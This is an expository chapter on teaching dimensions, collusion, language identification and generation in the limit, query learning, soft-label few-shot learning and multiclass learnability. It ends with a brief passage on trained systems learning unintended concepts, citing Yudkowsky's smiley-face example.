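The *preference-based teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest concept under the best possible preference order over concepts. Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) worked it out for several infinite classes in *Preference-based Teaching*. The numbers in this table are for teachers who use only positive examples.

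| Class | Examples needed | What the teacher can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on the real line | 1 | the cut-off itself |
| Upright boxes in any number of dimensions | 2 | two opposite corners |
| Convex polygons with at most k corners | k | the corners |
| All sums that use at most k given whole numbers | k | the given numbers |

One concept in the last class is the set of postage amounts that someone can make from 6-cent and 10-cent stamps: 0, 6, 10, 12, 16, 18 and so on. Any concept in the class that contains 6 and 10 also contains all their sums, so the target is the smallest concept that fits. The target is also the smallest fitting concept in the other three classes, so a learner that prefers smaller concepts will choose correctly. Find-S had this preference when it learned about Aldo's days.

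Choosing the examples greatly reduces how many are needed. The strip argument showed that 29 random temperatures were enough to get the swimmer's cut-off approximately right, and 174 random points were enough for an upright rectangle. A teacher can convey the exact cut-off with one example and the exact rectangle with two. However, the teacher must be able to show a point exactly on the boundary. If the thermometer reads only to a tenth of a degree, the learner can't get the cut-off more precisely than that.

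Gao and colleagues also studied concepts with a flat boundary, such as everything on or above a sloping line through a fixed point. If the line isn't vertical, two examples are enough. The teacher first labels a point directly below the fixed point "no", so the learner knows the target lies above the line. The teacher then labels a point on the downhill part of the line "yes". A learner that prefers lines close to horizontal will tilt its line just far enough to include that point, which gives the target. Two examples are also enough for boundaries through a fixed point in any higher dimension, and at most six are needed if the boundary can be anywhere. If the examples are chosen at random, the number needed grows with the number of dimensions.

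An older model, *recursive teaching*, starts with the concepts that are easiest to teach, removes them from the class and repeats the process on the rest. For finite classes, it needs the same number of examples as preference-based teaching. But it can't start on the real cut-offs, because none of them has a finite teaching set within the full class.

These results all require the learner to have the preference the teacher expects. If a learner preferred larger rectangles, it would include points far outside the two corners, and no further positive example could correct it. With positive examples alone, the learner has to prefer a smaller concept to any larger one that contains it, since every positive example of the smaller concept also fits the larger one.

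### One example as a code word

If the teacher and learner can agree on any code they like, one example is enough to specify any concept in a countable class, however complicated the concept is. Suppose they number the concepts and agree that the whole number i stands for concept i. If the even numbers are concept 1 and the primes are concept 2, the teacher conveys "even" with "1: no" and "prime" with "2: yes". Both labels are correct, but the learner ignores them and looks up the number. A countable domain has only countably many finite samples, so no scheme could cover an uncountable class.

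Most people would call this cheating, because the learner decodes a message instead of learning from the labels. Researchers call it *collusion* and have found it hard to define. Gao and colleagues point out that one could describe any teaching of an exact concept as coding, since the teacher sends a set of examples and the learner turns it into a concept.

The usual definition is a test that Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed in 1996. If a learner names a concept after seeing the teacher's sample, it must still name that concept after seeing any additional correct examples. The number code fails this test. The examples "1: no, 2: yes" include the teacher's whole sample for "even" and the whole sample for "prime". They are also correct for both concepts, because 1 is neither even nor prime and 2 is both. The test therefore requires the learner to answer both "even" and "prime" after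 seeing the same examples, but it can give only one answer.

Two concepts *clash* if each one fits the sample that the teacher uses for the other. A teacher's choice of samples is *non-clashing* if no two concepts in the class clash. No learner can pass Goldman and Mathias's test if any two concepts clash, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that some learner can pass it whenever the choice is non-clashing.

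If two concepts clash, both fit the combined sample, so the learner would have to give two answers to it, as with "even" and "prime". If no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose teaching sample is among them. There can't be two such concepts, because each would fit the other's teaching sample. Adding more correct examples therefore never changes a correct answer.

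### What the non-clashing condition still allows

Preference-based teaching always meets this condition, but so do some methods that need fewer examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider four concepts, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. Each number belongs to two of them, so a single labelled example always leaves two candidates. Yet the teacher can convey each concept with one example, the number listed first, labelled "yes". For {1, 2}, the teacher shows 1. That example also fits {4, 1}, but for {4, 1} the teacher would show 4, which is not in {1, 2}.

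No fixed order of preference produces these answers, because the learner's choices form a cycle. After "1: yes", it chooses {1, 2} over {4, 1}. After "2: yes", it chooses {2, 3} over {1, 2}. After "3: yes", it chooses {3, 4} over {2, 3}, and after "4: yes", it chooses {4, 1} over {3, 4}. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that non-clashing teaching corresponds to a learner whose preferences can depend on which concepts still fit the examples.

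We can use the same idea to teach all 256 concepts in the eight-object world. First we sort the objects into four pairs, each with a red and a blue object of the same size and shape. The teacher then labels one object in each pair, following this rule for the large round ones:

| The target includes | The teacher shows |
|---|---|
| neither object | large red round: no |
| only the blue one | large blue round: yes |
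| both objects | large red round: yes |
| only the red one | large blue round: no |

For any two rows of the table, at least one row's example contradicts the other row's target, so no concepts clash. Four examples are therefore enough to convey any of the 256 concepts. Without such an agreement, the teacher needs all eight labels. A fixed order of preference doesn't reduce that number, because the teacher must still rule out every other concept to convey the least preferred one.

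Four is the best possible. If two concepts differ on only one object, at least one of their samples must label that object, or the concepts would clash. There are 8 × 128 = 1,024 such pairs, and each label in a concept's sample prevents a clash in only one of them. The 256 samples must therefore contain at least 1,024 labels, an average of four per sample. The same count for n objects gives an average of at least n/2 labels per sample. So no fixed number of examples is enough for the class of all finite sets of whole numbers, even though the number code needed only one.

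The non-clashing condition therefore prevents the most extreme codes, but the teacher and learner still have to agree on a rule. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the table would give an equally good rule. The label in "large red round: no" is correct under both rules, but it means that the target includes neither object under the original rule and only the blue object under the swapped one. Like a restricted class or a ranking, the condition limits how a learner may read its examples, but the learner still has to know which permitted reading the teacher intends.

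The most efficient agreement can also be hard to find. Deciding whether one positive example per concept is enough for a finite class is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of finding a consistent concept for scenes with two objects. If the learner must follow a fixed order of preference, a computer can answer this question in time proportional to the size of the input.

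When Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced non-clashing teaching, they knew of no class for which it needed more examples than the class's VC dimension. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) argues that no finite class needs more.

### Examples that never stop coming

A learner without a teacher may have to take examples in whatever order they arrive. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a model of this situation, partly to describe how children learn a language. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, explain that children hear many correct sentences, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong.

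In Gold's model, the learner receives an endless sequence of examples and names a concept after each one. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, from some point on, every concept it names is correct. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

Negative examples make it much easier to single out a concept. Yang and colleagues show that a learner can identify any concept in a countable class if every member of the domain eventually appears with its label. The learner names the first concept on its list that fits the examples so far. Only finitely many concepts come before the target, and an example eventually rules out each of them.

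Gold proved that if the stream contains only members of the target, and every member eventually appears, no learner can identify a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. One example is the class of all finite sets of whole numbers together with the set of all positive whole numbers.

For any learner, we can build a stream of examples on which it fails. The stream repeats 1 until the learner outputs {1}, as it eventually must if it can identify that set. The stream then repeats 2 until the learner outputs {1, 2}, then repeats 3, and so on. If the learner never outputs one of these sets, it has failed to identify a finite set. If it outputs all of them, the stream includes every whole number, so the target is the infinite set, but the learner has output a wrong finite set infinitely many times.

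This class would be easy to learn without the infinite set, because the learner could always name the set of numbers it had seen so far and would be right once every member had appeared. If the class kept the infinite set but the learner also saw negative examples, it could name the infinite set until the first "no" and then switch to the set of numbers labelled "yes" so far.

Gold's theorem covers many classes that people would like to learn, such as the *regular languages*, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The regular languages include every finite set of strings and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify them all from positive examples alone.

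### Tell-tale sets

Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can identify a countable class in the limit from positive examples if and only if every concept in the class has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a concept C is a finite set of members of C that is not contained in any concept in the class that is a proper subset of C.

In the class of all sets of multiples (multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on), the number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the other concepts that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, which are all larger sets. In Gold's example, the infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers is itself a smaller concept in the class.

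A learner that knows the tell-tales names the first concept on its list that contains everything it has seen and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If that concept is wrong, the target still contains its tell-tale, so the target can't be a proper subset of that concept. The target must then have a member outside the concept, and the learner moves on when that member appears. The tell-tale therefore guarantees that a later positive example will rule out a wrong answer, but not that the current answer is right.

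Tell-tales are closely related to the non-clashing samples that prevent collusion. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, state the connection as a theorem, which they credit to Angluin's 1980 work and to Mousawi and Zilles (2024). For any countable class, these three conditions are equivalent:

- Some learner can identify the class in the limit from positive examples.
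- Every concept in the class has a tell-tale.
- A teacher can assign every concept a finite set of positive examples so that no two concepts clash.

Non-clashing samples are always tell-tales. If one concept were a proper subset of another and contained the larger concept's sample, the larger concept would also contain the smaller one's sample, and the two would clash. We can turn tell-tales into non-clashing samples by going through the list of concepts in order. For each earlier concept that doesn't contain the current one, we add to the current concept's tell-tale a member that the earlier concept lacks. Then no two concepts clash. If the earlier concept doesn't contain the later one, the later one's sample has a member outside the earlier concept. Otherwise, the later concept is a proper subset of the earlier one and lacks part of the earlier one's tell-tale.

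Charikar and colleagues asked whether it helps a learner to give several answers at once. Their example is the class containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits into a set that leaves out some other integer. But a learner allowed two answers can always give the set of all integers and the set that leaves out only the first integer, in some fixed ordering, that hasn't yet appeared among the examples. From some point on, one of the two answers will always be correct.

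Two answers are no longer enough if the class also includes every set that leaves out two integers. In general, k answers are enough exactly when we can divide the class into k parts, each of which a learner could identify on its own. Even when one of the k answers is right, the learner may not find out which.

### Producing new members without naming the concept

A learner may be able to name new members of a concept it can't identify. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, illustrate this with the cut-offs on the integers plus the set of all integers. No learner can identify this class from positive examples, because the set of all integers has no tell-tale. But once the learner has seen one member, such as 12, it knows that every larger integer is in the target. It can therefore keep naming new members forever without learning where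 the cut-off is or whether there is one.

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a task they call *generation in the limit* is possible for every countable collection of infinite sets. After each positive example, the learner has to name something it hasn't yet seen, and from some point on, everything it names must belong to the target set. The sets have to be infinite because a finite one would run out of new members.

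The learner can do this by listing the concepts and considering one more after each example. It drops any concept that doesn't fit the examples, and sets aside any that isn't contained in every fitting concept earlier on the list. It then names a new member of the last concept remaining. Eventually, the examples rule out every concept listed before the target that doesn't contain all of it, so the target is among those that remain. The last remaining concept is then either the target or a subset of it, so all its members are valid. The learner doesn't need to know which concept is the target, because moving from a concept to a subset of it is always safe.

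The learner may therefore produce only a small part of the target. Kalavasis and colleagues show that producing every unseen member, and nothing else, is possible exactly when the learner can identify the class. This makes sense, because the seen and unseen members together make up the whole target.

If the learner may miss finitely many members, it can succeed with some classes that it couldn't identify. Suppose the class contains the set of all whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. The learner can produce everything except the lowest number it hasn't seen. If the target leaves out 7, the learner will eventually exclude only 7. If the target is the full set, the learner always excludes one valid number, which changes as it sees more examples. For the class of regular languages, no learner can meet even this weaker standard.

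Generation can also take far fewer examples than identification. Suppose the class contains the set of all positive whole numbers and the fifteen sets that each leave out one number from 1 to 15. A tell-tale for the full set must include all fifteen numbers. But a learner that only has to generate needs no examples, because every concept in the class contains 16, 17, 18 and so on. Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for regular languages, and they report a theorem by Li and colleagues (2026) that one well-chosen example per concept is enough for generation from any countable collection.

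A learner can be right from some point on without knowing it. Mansouri and colleagues call generation *certifiable* if the learner can eventually establish that its current output is valid for every concept that still fits the examples. In Kleinberg and Wei's class, every concept leaves out exactly one whole number. If all the other numbers eventually appear, a learner can identify the target in the limit by assuming that the missing number is the lowest one it hasn't seen. But any unseen number could be the missing one, so at every stage the learner can be sure only of the numbers it has already seen. If it could ask whether individual numbers belong to the concept, it would eventually ask about the missing one, be told "no" and know the whole concept.

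### Learners that ask questions

Angluin studied two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner picks a member of the domain and asks whether it belongs to the target. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole concept. If the proposal is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a member of the domain that the proposal and the target label differently.

A single counterexample can replace many membership queries. If exactly one of n lockers contains a parcel, a learner that asks about one locker at a time may need n − 1 questions to find it. A learner that instead proposes "none of them contains a parcel" needs only one, because the only possible counterexample is the locker with the parcel.

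The learner already knew that this proposal was false. If it may propose only concepts in its class (*proper* hypotheses), it has to name one locker. The counterexample may then be that same locker, so the learner finds out only that the parcel isn't there and may again need n − 1 questions.

*Exact learning for infinite families of concepts* (Moshkov, 2022) sorts all infinite classes over infinite domains into seven groups by how many questions they require. The learner receives n members of the domain and must find out which of them belong to a hidden concept. It doesn't have to identify the concept on the rest of the domain. The table shows how the worst-case number of questions grows with n.

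| Moshkov's group | Membership queries | Equivalence queries, any hypothesis | Equivalence queries, proper hypotheses only | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | n | n | n | all sets of whole numbers |
| 3 | n | log n | about n | a cut-off together with a locker |
| 4 | n | log n | log n | intervals |
| 5 | n | constant | about n | lockers |
| 6 | n | constant | constant | single whole numbers |
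| 7 | log n | log n | log n | cut-offs |

Groups 1 and 2 differ in a technical property that doesn't affect the number of questions. We can make the lockers an infinite class by imagining rows of every length, each with a parcel in one locker. The parcel is in the first locker of every row, except possibly one.

Membership queries work well for cut-offs, where the learner can keep halving the range, but badly for intervals. An interval might contain only one of the n temperatures on the list, or none, so the learner may have to ask about all n.

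A learner using equivalence queries can halve the candidate labellings of the n things with each question. For each thing, it proposes the label that most of the remaining candidates give. Any counterexample shows that one of these majority labels is wrong, which eliminates at least half of the candidates. A finite VC dimension limits the number of labellings to a fixed power of n, so the number of questions grows no faster than log n.

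Allowing membership queries as well as equivalence queries makes little difference to this growth. It never reduces the growth from n to log n, or from log n to a constant.

Groups 1 and 2 consist of the classes with infinite VC dimension. When such a class shatters the list, each counterexample may reveal one label and nothing about the others, so the learner may have to ask n questions, as many as if it had asked for each label in turn.

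## Teaching more categories than there are examples

If a learner has to tell ten categories apart and each example belongs to only one of them, it needs ten examples to see each category once. It can manage with fewer if each label gives information about several categories. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020), in *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, imagine an alien zoologist who sees photographs of a horse and a rhinoceros, hears that a unicorn is something in between, and so gets some idea of three animals from two examples.

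Learning more categories than there are examples is called *less-than-one-shot learning*, because there is less than one example per category. It depends on *soft labels*, which divide an example among several categories, such as 60% in one and 40% in another. An ordinary, or hard, label puts an example in exactly one category.

### Any number of categories from two points

Sucholutsky and Schonlau adapt nearest-neighbour classification to soft labels. To classify a new point, the learner divides each example's label by its distance from that point, adds the results and picks the category with the highest total. Suppose there are two examples on a line, at 0 and 3, with these labels:

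| Category | Share of the example at 0 | Share of the example at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/5 | 0 |
| B | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| C | 0 | 3/5 |

A new point at x, between the two examples, is x away from the first and 3 − x from the second. Dividing each label by its distance ranks the categories in the same order as multiplying the first label by 3 − x and the second by x. In fifths, the totals are 3(3 − x) for A, 6 for B and 3x for C. A has the highest total up to 1, C has it from 2 to 3, and B has it in between, even though B isn't the largest share of either example.

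The same method works for any finite number of categories, n, with the examples at 0 and n. The shares in the first label fall by 1 part from the first category to the second, by 2 parts from the second to the third, and so on, up to a fall of n − 1 parts that brings the last category's share to zero. For four categories, the shares are 6, 5, 3 and 0 parts out of 14. The second label has the same shares in reverse order.

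At the point x, category i + 1 has i fewer parts than category i in the first label, which has weight n − x, and n − i more parts in the second, which has weight x. Its total minus category i's is therefore (n − i)x − i(n − x) = n(x − i). This is negative when x is below i and positive when x is above i, so the boundary between the two categories is at i, and each category gets a stretch one unit long.

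The number of examples stays at two as categories are added, but the labels have to become more precise. With ten categories, the first example's label gives them shares of 45, 44, 42, 39, 35, 30, 24, 17, 9 and 0 parts out of 285. If the teacher rounds these to whole percentages, the second and third categories both get 15%. The third has a larger share of the other example's label, so it scores higher than the second everywhere between the two examples, and no point there is assigned to the second category.

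The categories must also lie roughly along a line, as *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021) points out. The paper develops methods for finding groups of categories that lie nearly on a line and adjusting two soft-labelled points for each group. Other arrangements need different numbers of points. For six categories arranged as concentric circles, Sucholutsky and Schonlau needed 51 hard-labelled points in a nearly optimal layout, but only five soft-labelled points.

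Someone also has to work out the labels. Sucholutsky and Schonlau had earlier trained a neural network to recognise the ten handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy from five artificial images with soft labels. The network could learn from so few images only because an algorithm had condensed a large training set into them.

### Can people use soft labels?

Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment as evidence that people can learn three categories from two soft-labelled examples. The researchers showed 70 adults two stick-figure dinosaurs and presented the soft labels as DNA test results. For example, one dinosaur might be 75% species 3 and 25% species 2, and the other 75% species 1 and 25% species 2. The participants then saw 20 more dinosaurs, whose shapes changed gradually along a line, and judged which species each was most closely related to. They repeated the task with a second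 line of dinosaurs and the same percentages.

People gave the same answer at the same position on both lines 74% of the time, and pairs of people who had seen the same percentages agreed 68% of the time. If everyone had answered at random, both figures would have been 33%. The model that best fitted the answers first works out a typical member of each species and then compares new dinosaurs with these.

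The participants clearly used the percentages. But their high agreement doesn't show that they separated three categories, because two people who always named the species with the largest share would agree every time. Under Sucholutsky and Schonlau's rule, none of the experiment's 14 pairs of labels would give all three species their own stretch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can carry out the two-point construction.

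### Eight words from four drawings

People seldom describe things in percentages. In their 2025 experiment with four drawings of alien creatures, Sucholutsky and colleagues replaced percentages with made-up words that each either applied to a drawing or didn't. This table shows which drawings each word applied to.

| Word | Meaning | Drawing 1 | Drawing 2 | Drawing 3 | Drawing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
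| zorp | round body | no | no | yes | yes |
| vex | solid body | no | yes | no | yes |
| frek | solid left tip | yes | no | no | yes |
| brin | dashed top antenna | no | no | no | yes |
| nok | dashed left antenna | yes | no | no | no |
| larz | dashed right antenna | no | no | yes | no |
| quib | solid top tip | no | yes | no | no |
| yolm | solid right tip | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each row is a *feature code*, and k drawings allow 2ᵏ different codes. But a learner couldn't tell apart two features with opposite codes. If the round creatures were exactly the ones without a dashed top antenna, a word that applied to them could mean either "round" or "no dashed top antenna". So no two features can split the drawings into the same two groups. Each split corresponds to two opposite codes, so k drawings can teach at most 2ᵏ/2 = 2ᵏ⁻¹ features. This count includes one feature that all the drawings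 share.

If the features can occur in any combination, c of them describe 2ᶜ kinds of creature. With c = 2ᵏ⁻¹, the number of kinds is 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹. Four drawings give 256 kinds, five would give 65,536, and six would give more than four billion.

The labels supply only a small part of the information needed for this. There are 32 of them, four for each word, and they show only which drawings share a feature. The learner must already know what might count as a feature. If it knows that a word can mean either value of any of the eight attributes, there are 16 possible meanings. Four yes-or-no labels can form 16 patterns, and each meaning produces a different pattern on the four drawings, so the drawings are a teaching set for all 16 meanings.

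They stop being one if the learner considers more meanings. The fourth drawing is the only one with a dashed top antenna, but also the only one with a body that is both round and solid. A learner that allows conjunctions can't tell which of the two "brin" means. If a word could stand for any set of creatures, its four labels would leave 2²⁵² candidates and, by Mitchell's argument, would not determine whether the word applies to any of the other 252 kinds.

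The 256 categories are also closely related, because a creature's label is the list of words that apply to it. Anyone who knows the eight words can therefore label all 256 kinds. If each kind had an unrelated name, a learner would learn only four names from the four drawings.

### What people and models learned

Sucholutsky and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. In the first phase, 48 of the remaining 98 learned the words one at a time. For each word, an imaginary local expert pointed at the drawings it applied to, and the participants wrote down what they thought the word meant. The other 50 skipped this phase. Everyone then labelled 30 new creatures while the four drawings and their labels were in view.

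People who had gone through the first phase got all eight features right in about 40% of trials on average, compared with about 20% for the others. Random guessing would succeed once in 256 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 31 percentage points, so the first phase probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Scores varied widely. Among people who had gone through the first phase, the number of words they had worked out in it accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

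"Yolm" applied to all four drawings, so participants could not learn its meaning by comparing them. It could have meant "has antennas" or simply "alien", but 23 of the 48 participants worked out that it meant a solid right tip. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that participants expected the word to be useful and to resemble the others. Someone who had worked out the other seven words could also have noticed that the right tip was the only part without a word. Both explanations depend on participants assuming that a helpful teacher chose the vocabulary.

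The researchers gave the same task to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text. It scored 0.76 with the first phase and 0.5 without it, but these scores don't measure the same thing as the human ones. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe 0.5 as roughly chance level, which is true for a single yes-or-no feature but not for getting all eight right. The model's scores must therefore be the proportion of individual features it labelled correctly, so we can't conclude from 0.76 and 0.4 that it did better than people. If its errors were independent, a score of 0.76 would mean getting all eight right in 0.76⁸, or about 11%, of trials. Errors probably cluster, so this is only a rough guide.

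Two vision-only systems performed at chance on every feature except the body's shape and whether it was solid. Sucholutsky and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of language helps. Another possible explanation is that they reduced each system's description of a picture to two numbers before training a classifier on it, and two numbers may not preserve small details such as the tip of an antenna.

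### Tasks built from shared steps

Combining operations can also multiply the number of tasks a system learns. If each task has T steps and each step uses one of D operations, there are Dᵀ possible tasks. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these tasks a system must train on to be able to do the rest from a few demonstrations.

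They prove that D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks can be enough. The number comes from bounding the chance that the tasks miss an operation at some step. A random task uses a given operation at a given step with probability 1/D, so n tasks all miss it with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). There are DT pairs of an operation and a step, so the chance of missing at least one pair is at most DT × e^(−n/D), which equals 1% when n = D ln(100DT). With 15 operations and seven steps, 139 training tasks can be enough, out of about 171 million possible tasks.

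A learner that has seen every operation at every step can identify the operations in a new task one at a time. The theorem assumes that the learner gets unlimited demonstrations of each training task and chooses from a finite list of operations at each step, and that different operations produce noticeably different outputs. The theorem shows only that some learner can succeed, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether transformers do.

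In the main experiment, each task has a secret set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the string is 10110 and the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer is 1. The demonstrations include a *chain of thought*, which gives the running answer after each secret position, in this case 1, 0, 1.

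Strings of 15 digits with seven secret positions give 6,435 tasks. After training on 122 of them, the transformer was more than 95% accurate on the others. It needed about as many training tasks with three secret positions, although that family has only 455 tasks.

Transformers trained only on final answers did little better than chance on new tasks, even in a family of 45 tasks, no matter how many of those tasks they trained on. Without the running answers, each task is a single step with its own operation, so the learner gets no parts from one task that it can reuse in another. The chain of thought gives the learner seven labels per string instead of one, and these labels show how to divide the task into steps.

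The choice of training tasks mattered as much as the number. Abedsoltan and colleagues ran two tests with strings of ten digits and three secret positions:

- They removed every task that had both position 4 and position 6 among its secret positions. The transformer had still seen each of these positions in other tasks, and its accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2%.
- They removed every task that had position 5 as its second secret position. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, which is about chance.

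The theorem requires every operation to appear at every step, and the second test broke that condition. The transformer had used position 5 in the first and third steps but could not use it in the second, as a person presumably would. Such a gap is unlikely when tasks are selected at random, but someone collecting them by hand could easily leave one.

Training on a small fraction of the tasks was also enough in two other families. In one, the tasks were chains of additions and multiplications, and a few hundred training tasks were enough for more than 33 million. In the other, the system translated a word through a series of languages, and a few hundred training tasks were enough for about a million. However, the number of training tasks needed for translation grew in proportion to the length of the series, while the theorem predicts growth with its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest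 that this happens because errors build up from one step to the next.

Showing the parts of a task separately can also help. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared transformers on tasks that combine two exponential functions. One group was given examples of each function alone before the combined examples, and the other was given only combined examples. The first group performed better on combinations that had not appeared in training.

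Systems that control robots often lack this ability. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reports that models that act on camera images and written instructions can struggle with new combinations of skills they already have. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of subtasks, so training on all of them soon becomes impractical. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) argues that controlling how the training tasks differ from the new ones should matter more than covering every combination.

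### When the list of categories has no limit

A learner may face a huge number of categories without knowing of any parts they share. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems, where new products and restaurants keep appearing. Here, each hypothesis is a function that assigns one of many labels to every member of the domain.

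With two labels and a finite VC dimension, a learner can pick any hypothesis that fits a large enough sample. The same is true for any fixed, finite number of labels, with a suitable generalisation of the VC dimension. But Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) proved in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* that this approach can fail when the number of labels is infinite. For some classes, two learners can both always fit their samples, yet only one ever succeeds.

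We can picture their example as a secret society in a large town. Each member carries a card listing all the members, and everyone else carries a blank card. A person's label is whatever is on their card. The learner considers every possible society, including one with no members, and can identify the right one from a single member's card.

If a cautious learner has seen only blank cards, it guesses that the society has no members. If members make up at least 10% of the people it might meet, the chance of meeting none in 29 random encounters is less than 5%. If they make up less than 10%, the guess is wrong about less than 10% of people. So 29 examples are enough, as they were for the swimmer's cut-off.

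A reckless learner guesses that everyone it hasn't met belongs to the society. This fits the blank cards just as well. But if the society has no members and the town has a million residents, this learner is wrong about at least 99.9% of the residents after 1,000 blank cards. In an infinite town, no finite number of examples is enough for this learner. The class is learnable, but the learner also needs a preference among the hypotheses that fit.

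Sometimes even a good preference within the class isn't enough. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) considers only societies that contain exactly half the town. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents and the learner meets only non-members. After meeting 29, it has to name 500 members from the other 971 residents, 471 of whom are also non-members. On average, its list will wrongly include nearly half of all the non-members.

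A learner that may answer outside the class can guess "all cards are blank". This guess must be false, since every society in the class has 500 members, but it is right about everyone the learner is likely to meet. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use larger and larger towns to show that some classes can be learned only by a learner that may answer outside the class.

### Measuring classes with many labels

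The *Natarajan dimension* is one way to extend the VC dimension to many labels. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which we can choose two different labels per case so that the class contains every combination of those labels. Natarajan showed in 1989 that, when the number of labels is finite, a class is PAC learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. This result treats a learner as any function from samples to answers, even if no program can compute it. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) requires the learner to be a program and proves a matching result with a computable version of the dimension.

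For more than thirty years, nobody knew whether Natarajan's result also held for infinitely many labels. In 2014, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proposed a different measure, now called the *DS dimension*. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class produces a finite *pseudo-cube*. A pseudo-cube is a collection of labellings in which, for every labelling and every case, another labelling in the collection differs from it only on that case.

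This is close to the pairing in Mitchell's argument. If a learner knows only that the target belongs to a pseudo-cube and has seen the labels of all the cases except one, at least two labels are still possible for the remaining case. When there are only two labels, the only pseudo-cube is the set of all labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

With more labels, a pseudo-cube can be much sparser. Suppose the first of two cases can be A, B or C and the second can be X, Y or Z, and the class allows only these six labellings:

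AX, BX, BY, CY, CZ, AZ

Each label for one case leaves two possible labels for the other, so the DS dimension is 2. For example, if the first label is A, the second can be X or Z, and if the second is X, the first can be A or B. But the Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two labels for the first case both occur with the same two labels for the second. A and B, for instance, both occur with X but share no other label.

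In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) constructed a class with a Natarajan dimension of 1 and an infinite DS dimension. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had already proved that a class with infinite DS dimension can't be learned, so a finite Natarajan dimension doesn't guarantee learnability. Brukhim and colleagues also proved that every class with a finite DS dimension is PAC learnable. Together, these results show that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. Their learner narrows the possible labels for each case to a short list, then chooses from that list.

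The secret-society class has a DS dimension of 1, although it has a different label for every possible society. Any card with names on it determines everyone else's card, so a labelling that includes such a card has no neighbour that differs only on someone else's card.

It took longer to find out how many examples a learner needs. If the DS dimension is d and the allowed error is ε, Brukhim and colleagues' upper bound grew roughly as d^1.5/ε, while the best lower bound grew as d/ε. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, closed this gap by proving a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had made in 2014. He showed that

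m ≥ 9.64 × (d + log(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) already builds on this bound.

The Natarajan dimension still matters when no hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly, for example because some labels are wrong. In late 2025, Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of examples then depends on both dimensions. With Pabbaraju's improvement, it grows roughly as

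N/ε² + d/ε

where N is the Natarajan dimension and ε is now the allowed error beyond that of the best hypothesis in the class. Suppose N is 1 and d is 100. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the two terms are 100 and 1,000 when ε is 0.1, so the DS dimension matters more. When ε is 0.001, they are 1,000,000 and 100,000, and the Natarajan dimension matters more.

Many labels also make samples harder to compress. Every class with finite VC dimension has a compression scheme of fixed size, but Pabbaraju shows that a class with finite DS dimension may not. For some of these classes, the number of examples the learner must keep grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

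## When trained systems learn a concept nobody intended

A learner that correctly labels nearly every case from its usual source may still have learned the wrong concept, and the mistake shows only when the cases change.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this problem early on, in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He was responding to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that simple machines could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky imagines a sample in which pictures of smiles are labelled positive and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. A concept that includes only smiling people fits every label, but so does one that also includes tiny smiley faces built out of molecules, because the sample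 contains no molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine could easily tell such a thing from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial but doesn't settle whether they belong in the same category, which depends on what the person who labelled the pictures wanted.

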